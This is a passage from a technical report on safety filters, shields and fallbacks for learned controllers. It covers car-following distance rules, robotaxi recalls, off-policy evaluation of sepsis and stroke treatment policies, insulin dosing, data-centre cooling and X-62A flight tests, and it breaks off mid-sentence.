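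Preparing for deliberate interference matters most for machines that depend on public radio signals or a network connection, and less for a robot in a closed factory cell. In both settings, a wider safety margin and an independent sensor are the best first steps, because they also protect against dirty lenses and faulty wiring. A robust policy also helps, but the safety proof depends on the shield, so the shield's measurements need protection first.

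## Driving

Automated cars have most of the parts described so far, often under other names. Their constraints are following distances and traffic rules, and their usual fallback is to stop. Their developers assume certain roads, speeds and weather, much as a proof assumes a model.

### How far to stay behind another car

The obstacle in the running example stands still, but in traffic it is usually another moving car. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), sets the minimum gap between two cars at

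d_min = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max),

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at b_max, the hardest braking it could manage. The rear car accelerates at a for the whole response time and then brakes at only b_min.

Suppose the rear car travels at 15 m/s, with ρ = 0.1 s and a = 2 m/s², and b_min is the conformal bound of 5 m/s² from the earlier sections. It needs a gap of 24.6 m behind a stationary car. The switching rule gave 24 m because it assumed the car would hold its speed during the extra step instead of accelerating. If the front car is also travelling at 15 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², the minimum gap is 10.6 m. If both cars can be relied on to brake at 8 m/s², it is 1.9 m. Most of the 10.6 m comes from the assumed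 difference between the two cars' brakes, and RSS leaves that assumption to the designer.

RSS has similar rules for sideways distance, right of way and places with limited visibility. A car that follows them should never cause a collision if the assumptions hold, but another driver can still run into it.

Many cruise-control systems use a simpler rule, such as a gap of 3 m plus the distance covered in 1.5 seconds. At 15 m/s the gap is 25.5 m, enough to stop behind a stationary car when braking at 5 m/s². At 30 m/s the gap is 48 m, but stopping at the same braking rate takes 90 m. The rule works at high speed only because the car in front normally needs some distance to stop too.

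### Filtering trained cruise-control policies

*Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) used that simpler rule to test safety filters on 12 cruise controllers that had finished training. Eight came from offline RL, three imitated recorded driving and one followed a hand-designed formula. Each controller drove 200 simulated runs of up to 50 seconds behind a car that either braked once or drove in stop-and-go traffic. In some runs the controlled car was 20% heavier than normal, drove on a 3° slope or responded more weakly to commands. A run counted as safe if the car never came closer than the rule allowed and never collided.

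The conformal filter predicts the next state with eight vehicle models, which differ in mass, slope and response to commands. It then makes the smallest change to the policy's action that satisfies the distance rule in every model, with a margin for prediction error. If no action qualifies, it falls back to maximum braking. An adaptive version updates the margin from recent errors and drops models that fit poorly.

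Zhou and colleagues compared these filters with two that use control barrier functions.

| Filter | Safe runs, of 2,400 | Collisions | Intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,001 | 904 | – |
| Barrier function, one model | 1,785 | 0 | 8.1% |
| Conformal, fixed margin | 2,133 | 0 | 6.5% |
| Conformal, adaptive | 2,262 | 0 | 6.6% |
| Barrier function, eight models | 2,375 | 0 | 8.0% |

Every filter prevented all collisions, so the remaining violations were gaps that were too short. In a separate comparison, adding the conformal margin to an otherwise identical filter raised the number of safe runs from 1,993 to 2,102.

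But the safest filter had no conformal margin. It probably did better because it acts earlier. Its barrier function lets the car use up at most a fifth of its spare distance in one step, so if the gap is shrinking by 0.5 m per step, it intervenes once less than 2.5 m is left. The conformal filter with its fixed margin waits until about 0.6 m is left. The eight models also included the mass, slope and command response of every test condition, so this comparison provides little evidence about unanticipated shifts.

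The study also shows that a margin calibrated on single steps may not hold over a whole run. In one set of 120 runs, the margin covered 97% of errors in independent one-step tests, but every run had at least one error outside the margin, and 21% of the runs broke the distance rule. Almost all the large errors occurred while the car in front was changing speed, because the predictor assumes that car's speed is constant. A car braking at 4 m/s² loses 0.4 m/s in a 0.1-second step, but the margin allowed for an error of only 0.09 m/s.

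When Zhou and colleagues later added the front car's braking and acceleration to the model, the largest error fell to 0.0035. If the cause of an error is known, it is better to model it than to rely on the margin to cover it. Adapting the margin was also no substitute for choosing it well, since a fixed margin selected on development runs kept 162 of 180 test runs safe and the adaptive filter kept 158.

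All of this was tested in simulation, and the filters received exact speeds and distances. The hardware tests in earlier sections used much smaller machines, such as As and colleagues' remote-controlled racing car and Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot. Those tests are useful evidence about delays and wheel slip, but not about a passenger car on a public road.

### Traffic rules that last until something changes

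Public roads provide another kind of evidence, because companies that operate driverless taxis in the United States must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. They usually carry out the resulting recalls by updating the software. The operators' public accounts do not show how much of the planning is learned by RL, so the recalls can't be counted as failures of RL, but they are evidence of which requirements are hard to meet outside a simulator.

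Some traffic rules suit temporal logic well. A rule for school buses needs the operator "until":

always: if the car has stopped for a bus, it stays stopped until the bus's lights are off and its stop arm is in.

Cars operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, broke this rule. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus, then moved off while the bus's lights were still flashing or its arm was still out. The filing also mentions features meant to avoid holding up priority vehicles, so two sensible rules may have conflicted.

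Waymo updated the software, but the violations continued. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the update had failed, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations happened after the update. A correct formula would not be enough to prevent violations, because the car must also recognise the bus and its signals, and give the rule priority over others.

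A second recall that month concerned police officers directing traffic. In the collision that led to it, a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, and then something temporarily hid the officer from view. This is another "until" rule, because a car told to wait must wait until someone tells it to go. A controller that reacts only to what its sensors currently detect loses the instruction once the officer is hidden. The state therefore has to include the instruction, like the wetness of the road in the first section.

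### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed lanes in 2026, although the rule against doing so is easy to write down. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 entries into freeway construction zones. One happened on 11 April and five on 19 April, when cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp. The other seven happened on 18 May in the San Francisco Bay Area, where cars drove between cones marking a closed lane. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles.

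According to the filing, the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first cause is a badly ranked rule. Moving into a coned-off lane may be the best way to avoid a crash if the lane is empty, but not if people are working in it. The second is a perception failure, and may also be distribution shift if the cone layout differed from those in the training data. The filing does not break down the 13 entries by cause.

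Twelve of the 13 happened on two days. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake when they meet the same closure, so the number of independent tests in a large fleet is smaller than the number of trips.

Waymo's update improved the recognition of construction zones, ranked them above other freeway hazards and made cars slow down when they might be in one. The company began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, and all its driverless vehicles had the update by 29 June. But Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None involved a collision or an injury. Rivers says the resulting recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet, and that there is no final remedy yet.

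These counts show that the June update had not solved the problem, but not whether it reduced the error rate. Calculating that rate would require the number of closures the cars handled correctly. Waymo's expansion of its service area in August, reported in Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, also complicates the comparison.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. The department cited repeated entries into active construction zones despite earlier corrective actions, and a car that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles while they were slowing traffic, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other markets too.

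### Limiting where the car may drive

Taking cars off freeways changes their operational design domain (ODD), the conditions the developer designed the system for. An ODD may specify roads, speeds, weather and times of day. Evidence collected inside an ODD is of little use for predicting what happens outside it.

A car therefore has to stay inside its operational design domain and detect when conditions change. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio with a 40 mph (18 m/s) speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and continued at reduced speed. WSOC-TV's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that the flood swept the car into a creek and that crews recovered it four days later. Waymo recalled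 3,791 vehicles.

The car had already detected the water, so better detection alone would not have prevented this. The filing gives no cause, but the behaviour looks like a problem with the constraint. Slowing down makes most collisions less severe, so a penalty that shrinks as the car slows is often reasonable. But if the water is deep enough to carry the car away, driving into it slowly is no safer, and the constraint has to forbid entering it at any speed.

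On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. These restrictions take effect much sooner than a software redesign, but they depend on predicting where floods will occur.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also narrowed its ODD after a collision in Las Vegas in April 2025. A car was edging out of a driveway, and the Zoox vehicle made what NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) calls an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would pull into the lane. The car stopped instead. The Zoox vehicle had planned its path around the prediction and could not respond in time.

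The collision is an example of poor calibration. A planner that accounted for both possibilities would have slowed down until it was clear what the other driver would do. Zoox found that the fault occurred only above 40 mph. Two days after the collision, it resumed driverless service in areas with lower speed limits, and it released new software the following week. The recall covered 270 vehicles.

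An operator can keep a fleet safe by narrowing the ODD, just as a shield can keep a robot safe by blocking every action, but both make the system less useful. Without freeways, Waymo's cars take slower routes, and the company cannot offer some trips at a competitive time or price.

### The stop as a fallback

When a car can't continue, its automated driving system is supposed to bring it to a minimal risk condition, which the engineering body SAE International defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The system may do this by braking in the lane or pulling over. This manoeuvre serves as the fallback controller described in the earlier sections, and the stopped state is meant to be that controller's invariant set.

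Whether a stopped car is safe depends on where it stops. In June 2026, a Zoox vehicle drove into heavy smoke that hid a fire scene with no cones around it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes how the vehicle braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped inside the scene, where it could have obstructed the firefighters. It then reversed out with guidance from a remote operator. Zoox recalled all 105 of its driverless vehicles because the software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke.

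The underlying problem was distribution shift in the sensor inputs. The brakes worked, but the system had not treated the smoke as a hazard to avoid. The car stopped too late for stopping alone to be enough, so it needed a second fallback, the remote operator.

A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 shows that a fallback can injure someone. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 m. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month and explained in its report to NHTSA that the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The car therefore pulled over when it should have stayed where it was.

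After a minor side impact, pulling over protects the passengers and clears the lane, but if a person is under the car, any movement is dangerous. Pulling over and staying put both end with the car at rest, so checking only the final state would accept either. Verification has to cover every state along the way, as it does in model predictive shielding, and the state has to include the person. A collision also makes perception less reliable just when the choice of fallback most depends on it.

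### What approval rules require

Some regulators make a fallback a condition of approval. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane while a human driver remains available. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the car must begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request. During the manoeuvre it should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s², the same figure the running example uses for a wet road. Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, also requires a manoeuvre that brings the car to a minimal risk condition.

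Such rules guarantee that a fallback exists, but it may not be safe in every situation. The Cruise car caused part of the harm by executing its fallback. Approval tests therefore need to include bad starting points, such as the moments after a collision or a road where stopping would block an ambulance.

The United States had no final federal standard for the competence of automated driving systems in July 2026. Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke* reports that NHTSA aims to complete one before President Trump's current term ends. Meanwhile, the agency can exempt unusual vehicles from its existing rules, and it has granted Zoox an exemption until 31 July 2028 (Federal Register, 2026).

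Much of the control therefore comes after a failure, through recalls and state permits. California's ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Evidence about these situations, in which the cars failed, is more informative here than a low crash rate across all roads.

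### What is in service

Driverless taxis now operate on a large scale. Waymo runs in 15 US cities and reported more than half a million trips a week in May 2026. Zoox's fleet is much smaller. Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. A Los Angeles Times analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling.

These services are evidence that automated driving can work within a limited ODD with help from remote staff. It is unclear from public accounts how much of the planning RL does, so the services are not evidence that an RL policy under a verified shield can drive at that scale. The evidence for that combination still comes from simulations such as Zhou and colleagues' and from small robots.

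Waymo's recalls are also consistent with its safety record, because a fleet can have a low crash rate over millions of ordinary trips and still repeatedly mishandle closed lanes.

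## Healthcare

Hospitals cannot let a half-trained policy try out treatments on patients, whereas a driving policy can make its worst mistakes in a simulator. As Zhao (2026) explains in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, most medical RL is therefore offline, meaning the policy learns from the records of past patients. Researchers also use such records for off-policy evaluation, which estimates how patients would have fared if the finished policy had chosen their treatment.

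### When hardly any patient matches the policy

Importance weighting, which Dejavu uses to test robot policies, is also common in medicine. It gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment the new policy would probably have chosen. Suppose the policy always picks one treatment in each state, and clinicians picked the same one with probability 0.1 at each of five steps. Then only one patient in 100,000 (0.1⁵) received the policy's whole course of treatment. That patient gets a weight of 100,000, and all the others get zero.

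In a data set of 20,000 patients, there is an 82% chance that no patient matches. If exactly one patient matches, and that patient survived, the estimated survival rate is 100,000/20,000, or 500%. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by 20,000 keeps the estimate between 0 and 100%, but the estimate is then just that patient's outcome.

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted patients who would provide as much information as the weighted ones. Lee (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, calculated it for a language-model policy that treats sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. For 500 test patients, the effective sample size was 1.9, and one patient carried two-thirds of the total weight, even though a cap on extreme probability ratios took effect at 47% of the treatment steps.

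Fitted Q-evaluation does not need patients whose recorded treatment matches the new policy. It trains a model, which can use every recorded step, to predict the long-term reward of each treatment under that policy. Lee uses this method too and points out that the effective sample size of the weights does not measure the method's reliability. But the model's predictions for treatments that clinicians rarely gave are still guesses.

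### The AI Clinician

The best-known medical RL system is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). Every four hours, it recommended doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Its reward depended on whether the patient was alive after 90 days. According to IEEE Spectrum's *"AI Clinician" Makes Treatment Plans for Patients With Sepsis*, the researchers trained it on 17,000 cases and tested it on the records of 79,000 others. Its recommended treatments appeared more likely to keep patients alive than the ones doctors had given.

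*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) showed how such results can mislead. The group included three of the AI Clinician's developers. They trained policies on data from 19,275 sepsis patients, and the policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm selected minimal treatment, which had no bad results on record because hardly any of them had received it.

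The policies also depended on arbitrary choices. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 100 groups and used the groups as states. When they repeated the sorting from a different random start, the new policy matched the original on only 26% of treatment choices. A model built from the records gave one policy a value of about 70, although a policy that prevented every death would be worth only about 50.

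In 2019, Jeter and colleagues criticised the AI Clinician and reported that a policy of never giving drugs scored better than the clinicians in most of their test runs. This can happen if, for example, 50 mildly ill patients receive no drugs and two die, while 50 severely ill patients receive drugs and 20 die. The overall death rate is 22%, but the no-drug policy's estimated death rate is 4% because only the mildly ill patients match that policy.

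Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that their policy was quite different, because it gave higher vasopressor doses than clinicians did. They had also restricted it to treatments that clinicians chose relatively often. In 513 of its 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment.

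This reply shows that the AI Clinician was not simply withholding treatment, but the matching problem remains. The average patient in the data went through about 14 steps. Even if clinicians had chosen the recommended treatment half the time, only about one patient in 16,000 would have received it at every step. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that off-policy evaluation is very difficult and described the system as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

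### When to start vasopressin

Patients in septic shock usually receive norepinephrine first, and doctors may then add a second vasopressor, vasopressin. The more recent OVISS study (2025) used RL to decide only when to add vasopressin. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* reports that its policy typically started vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.20 μg/kg/min, compared with 0.37 in practice.

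Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) assess OVISS in *ABC'S of AI*. The study covered more than 14,000 patients and projected that following the policy would reduce the odds of death by 19%. Randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs show a much smaller effect, possibly none. Both results could be right, because the trials did not test the policy's timing, but Murray and colleagues advise caution.

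One concern is the reward, which subtracted 20 points if the patient died and added 1 each time the norepinephrine dose fell. Ignoring a slight discount on later rewards, 21 reductions would outweigh a death. Another concern is missing information, such as whether the patient received the right antibiotics in time. An unmeasured factor that raised both the chance of receiving vasopressin and the risk of the outcome by 46% could explain the whole projected benefit (an E-value of 1.46).

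OVISS did not test its policy on new patients. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* describes a separate trial that compares two fixed thresholds for adding vasopressin in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Doctors are advised to add it when the dose of other vasopressors is equivalent to 0.1 or 0.4 μg/kg/min of norepinephrine, and the main outcome is death within 28 days. The trial can show whether starting vasopressin earlier helps on average, but not whether an RL policy can choose the right moment for each patient.

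### When the reward reflects the illness

Survival is a natural reward, but it is known only long after most of the decisions and depends heavily on how ill the patient was beforehand. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, examined this problem using records of 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea. The policies chose drugs to prevent further clots, and the reward was based mainly on a disability score three months later, ranging from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

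Even with only two decisions per patient, importance weighting left an effective sample size of 0.21%, or about 94 patients, so Rhee relied on fitted Q-evaluation. The policy appeared to beat the physicians by 0.0069 reward points (p = 0.048). With an added penalty for early deterioration, the advantage grew to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002).

Rhee then predicted each patient's disability score from information available before treatment and based the reward on the difference between the predicted and actual scores. A patient predicted to score 4 who ends at 3 now counts as a success, while one predicted to score 1 who ends at 2 counts as a failure. After a similar correction to the deterioration penalty, the advantage fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.29).

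The correction may also remove some genuine benefit, up to 27% by Rhee's estimate, but adding that back would raise the advantage only to about 0.0034. Before the correction, the result had an E-value of 18.37, which seems to rule out all but a very strong hidden factor. The E-value did not reveal the problem because the distortion came from the effect of severity, which was in the records, on the reward.

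### A shield built from patient records

A maximum dose is the simplest safety constraint in medicine, since a program can reject any higher dose before it reaches the patient. Zhao argues that such rules should not exist only as large penalties in the reward. However, a fixed limit does not block a normal dose that is dangerous for a particular patient.

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) builds a more specific check from recorded data. Like the interval shield from Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, this shield assumes the worst transition probabilities that fit the data, but it does not need a simulator that can try every action. The designer specifies the unsafe states, the goal states and the possible transitions. The shield removes any action whose worst-case probability of failing to reach the goal safely exceeds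 a limit θ. The method then improves on past practice only where the records contain enough examples of an action.

The interval around each estimated probability extends √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) on either side of the estimate, where N is the number of times the action appears in that state and δ is the permitted chance of error. If 1,000 transitions share a 10% total chance of error equally, δ is 0.0001 for each. An action with 50 examples then has a margin of 31 percentage points, and one with 5,000 has a margin of 3. Rarely used treatments therefore look riskier, and a medical policy should be pessimistic in this way.

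Past practice serves as the fallback. Suppose clinicians gave treatment A to 60% of similar patients, B to 38% and C to 2%, and there are too few examples of C to judge its benefit. The new policy keeps C at 2% and gives the other 98% to whichever of A and B looks better. If the shield blocks B, however, the method divides B's original 38% equally between A and C, which raises C to 21%. C must have passed the safety check, but its benefit is still unknown. A hospital would do better to give B's share to A, the established treatment.

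Galesloot and colleagues prove that, at a chosen confidence level, the shield permits only actions that still allow the true risk to be kept within θ. Like some shields described earlier, it does not count risks already taken, so the risk over a whole course of treatment may exceed θ.

The proof accounts for uncertainty from having too few records, but not from missing information. If doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who looked sicker than their test results suggested, more records would only narrow the interval around the wrong probability.

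The limit θ is also hard to set for patients who are in danger under any treatment. In the AI Clinician's data, 22.5% of patients died, so for many of them no treatment could have kept the risk of death below 20%. For these patients, the method permits the action closest to the limit and others almost as safe, but the proof no longer applies.

Galesloot and colleagues tested the method on four small simulated problems, including a maze game and a slippery lake, not on medical data. With few records, the shielded policies usually performed better than the unshielded ones, especially in the worst 1% of 1,000 repetitions. In the maze game, even the shielded policies' worst runs scored better than the unshielded average. On the lake, policies trained on little data stayed safe by never reaching the goal. A medical policy that behaved this way would avoid every risky treatment, and the patient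 would never recover.

A system can also abstain from choosing a treatment. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that reports its confidence, flags treatments that are rare in the records and offers several options. This leaves the decision to a clinician, so abstaining is safe only if one is available in time.

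### Other hospitals and faulty records

A policy may learn one hospital's practices along with the effects of its treatments. Zhao recommends testing on data from other hospitals and later years, because a random split of one data set hides these differences. Such tests still do not reveal the shift that the policy itself may cause by changing how patients are treated.

The choice of test hospitals can also make a policy look more widely applicable than it is. Komorowski and colleagues excluded any hospital with doubtful data, including many that did not record infusion pump rates. This was sensible for research, but the results provide little evidence of how the policy would perform in hospitals with poor records, where it would receive incomplete data.

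The remaining records can be wrong in ways that affect safety. Zhao notes that an entry may show only that a doctor ordered a drug, not that the patient received it. In the stroke study, about 80% of records lacked the neurological score from the day after admission, and the standard reward treated the missing change in score as zero. A policy can therefore receive false observations even when nobody has tampered with the data.

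### Insulin dosing

Insulin dosing is a more promising use for RL because feedback arrives within hours, sensors can measure glucose continuously, and researchers can simulate patients with type 1 diabetes. In *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management*, Taku, Gupta and Singhal (2026) set out to personalise doses with a deep Q-network, an RL method that estimates the long-term value of each possible dose. *Toward adaptive therapeutic timing* (2026) lists an earlier RL controller that was compared with conventional controllers in 30 simulated patients.

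Other kinds of systems have been tested on real patients. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 149 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes to insulin doses recommended by AI or chosen by senior physicians. It does not describe the AI system as RL. Commercial closed-loop systems, which use a glucose sensor to adjust an insulin pump, are already in use. *Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System in Asian Patients* followed a very small group, apparently nine people, judging by its confidence intervals. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* combines trials of one such product.

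| System | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RL controller | 30 simulated patients | Median glucose risk score fell from 8.34 to 4.24 |
| AI dose recommendations | 149 hospital patients, 5 days | 76.4% of time in target range, compared with 73.6% under physicians |
| Hybrid closed loop | About 9 patients, 24 weeks | 78.8% of time in target range |
| Control-IQ closed loop | 547 patients in six trials | 10 percentage points more time in a narrower range than with standard therapy |

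The target glucose range is 70 to 180 mg/dL, and the narrower range is 70 to 140 mg/dL. The systems cannot be ranked from these results because the patients, durations and measures differ. But the results do set a standard for a new RL controller, which has to improve on closed-loop systems that already work in patients, and outperforming fixed doses in a simulator does not show that it can.

The difference of 2.7 percentage points in Ying and colleagues' trial could be due to chance, because its 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 8.0. The trial aimed to show that the AI system was no more than 6 points worse than the physicians, and it succeeded. Neither group had an episode of severe low blood sugar, but the trial lasted only five days and took place in a specialist ward.

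A closed-loop controller also needs protection from sensor errors. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL and the sensor reads 80 mg/dL too high. The controller may give two units too many, which would take the patient from 110 to a dangerous 30 mg/dL. A shield that uses the same reading would approve the dose. A limit on the total insulin given over the past few hours does not depend on the glucose reading, so it still works when the sensor is wrong.

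### Can a clinician be the fallback?

In Ying and colleagues' trial, physicians reviewed each day's recommendations on their morning rounds and accepted 752 of 760. The 1.1% intervention rate may mean that the recommendations were good, or it may reflect automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice without enough scrutiny. The trial cannot distinguish these explanations because it did not include deliberately wrong recommendations to see whether the physicians would catch them.

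The conditions were also favourable, since each patient needed one decision a day and specialists reviewed it. In an intensive care unit with 20 patients, a recommendation for each patient every four hours would give clinicians 120 to review each day. If 1% are dangerous and clinicians catch 90% of those, one gets through about every eight days. If they catch only half, one gets through every day or two. The system's safety depends directly on this detection rate, which the trial did not estimate.

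*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) studies how intensive care clinicians respond to advice based on the AI Clinician, and treats it as an open question whether clinicians do better with such a system. Zhao recommends recording how often clinicians override a policy and how long they take to respond, and warns that frequent alerts can make them less attentive.

Response time matters for the same reason as in the Simplex architecture. If a clinician needs ten minutes to reach the patient, the system has to raise the alarm while the patient can still safely wait ten minutes. It also needs a default for when nobody responds, such as a standard treatment protocol that a clinician has approved for that patient. A clinician who does respond can then improve on that default.

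### Software that changes after approval

Medical practice changes, so a policy and its shield will need updates. In the United States, a 2022 law allows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. Under guidance the agency finalised in December 2024, a plan for an AI device describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application.

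Recalculating a shield every few months from new records could fit such a plan, provided the manufacturer specifies the method and pass criteria in advance. A policy that learns continuously from its patients is harder to fit, because nobody can describe beforehand everything it might learn.

The policy also limits the data available for updating it. If clinicians accept 99% of its recommendations, the new records contain very few patients who received anything else, so the hospital collects almost no data that could show the policy is wrong.

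## Robots, aircraft and industrial plants

Engineers can let a learned policy and the existing controller run the same cooling plant on alternate days, which avoids the one-sided data that hospitals have. Poor decisions are also rarely dangerous in a cooling plant, so RL has run real plants for months at a time.

### Cooling data centres and buildings

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a learned system that, by August 2018, was directly controlling the cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks used readings from thousands of sensors to predict how possible actions would affect energy use. The system dropped any action with a low confidence estimate and any that broke the operators' constraints. It sent the best remaining action to the data centre, where the local control system checked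 it against separate limits. If the learned system still violated a constraint, control switched automatically to a neutral state. The operators could also return to the existing rule-based controller at any time.

The energy saving grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later, even though Google had restricted the system to a narrow operating range, which sacrificed some efficiency. These are Google's own figures, measured against the plants' past performance, so other changes may have contributed to the saving. Gamble and Gao do not report how often the system broke a constraint or the fallback took over.

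*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count this system as confirmed RL, because it may have been a form of predictive control. But *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes its RL algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres. The team came from DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building-management systems, so the comparison is reasonable evidence that the data centres used RL too.

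Luo and colleagues tested their algorithm on a university's chiller plant and on a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, the system

1. samples about 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy 59 fixed limits on the actions,
2. uses an ensemble of neural networks to predict energy use and 24 other quantities, such as temperatures, that should stay within limits,
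3. discards any combination for which a prediction plus a multiple of the ensemble's spread exceeds a limit, and
4. usually chooses the combination with the lowest cautious estimate of energy use, but sometimes tries a less certain one to gather data.

Suppose the water must stay below 7 °C, the prediction is 6.6 °C and the multiple is 1. The action passes if the spread is 0.3 °C but not if it is 0.5 °C. This margin is not calibrated, and Luo and colleagues claim only that the limits hold if the predictions are correct. The building's own control system then runs its safety checks and can change the action.

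At each site, the learned policy and Trane's controller alternated daily for three months. Luo and colleagues excluded the first two hours after each handover and compared the two on hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The policy used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It saved less in hot weather with high demand, when the equipment runs near capacity and there is little to optimise.

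The policy kept the 24 predicted quantities within their limits about as often as Trane's controller did. Both sometimes broke the limits, partly because the engineers had set some too tightly. Performing about as well as normal practice doesn't guarantee that the policy will stay within the limits, but it was good enough here because the building managers could tolerate small violations.

Writing the constraints took a lot of work. The managers could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every rule in advance. Some combinations of limits left no permitted action, so the engineers had to work out which were necessary.

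The old controller had kept many settings constant, so the networks trained on its records learned to predict energy use while ignoring the actions. Luo and colleagues detected this by changing a chiller's temperature setting by 0.5 °F in the model and checking whether the predicted energy use changed as engineers expected. A network can have a small average error on old data and still fail this test, so the test is useful for any policy trained on a fixed controller's records.

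### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 fighter that the US Air Force has modified for experiments. Learned agents first flew it in December 2022. They had learned air combat through billions of simulations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Those simulations did not include the loads that would break the airframe, so the team had to add load limits before the live flights.

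The aircraft also has a system of "safety trips" that dates from the late 1990s and, according to The Air Current, monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. This Simplex arrangement works the same way whatever software is flying the aircraft. The team could therefore change flight-critical code during testing. The U.S. Air Force says the team changed more than 100,000 lines over 21 test flights.

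DARPA (2023), the defence research agency that ran the programme, reported no major problems on the first flights but some differences from simulation. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the pilots never had to take control from the agents in the 21 flights before the dogfights. At 95% confidence, zero takeovers in 21 flights is compatible with a takeover rate of up to 13% per flight. The software also kept changing, so the flights did not all test the same agent. The magazine does not report how many automatic safety trips occurred.

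In September 2023, an agent flew an F-16 in dogfights against a human pilot in another F-16. The results are classified, but the aircraft came within 2,000 feet (610 m) of each other at 1,200 mph (536 m/s). If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds from a collision, too little time for a safety pilot to notice an error and correct it. Human supervision at such moments depends on rules that keep the aircraft from getting any closer.

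### A safety filter in flight

A different safeguard flew on the same aircraft in September 2024. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a filter called Guardrails that enforces limits on altitude, position and g-force (the load from acceleration, as a multiple of normal gravity). For altitude and position, its fallback is a level 180-degree turn. The filter simulates this turn from the current state and calculates h, the smallest margin to any limit during the turn. It then blends the pilot's command with the fallback's:

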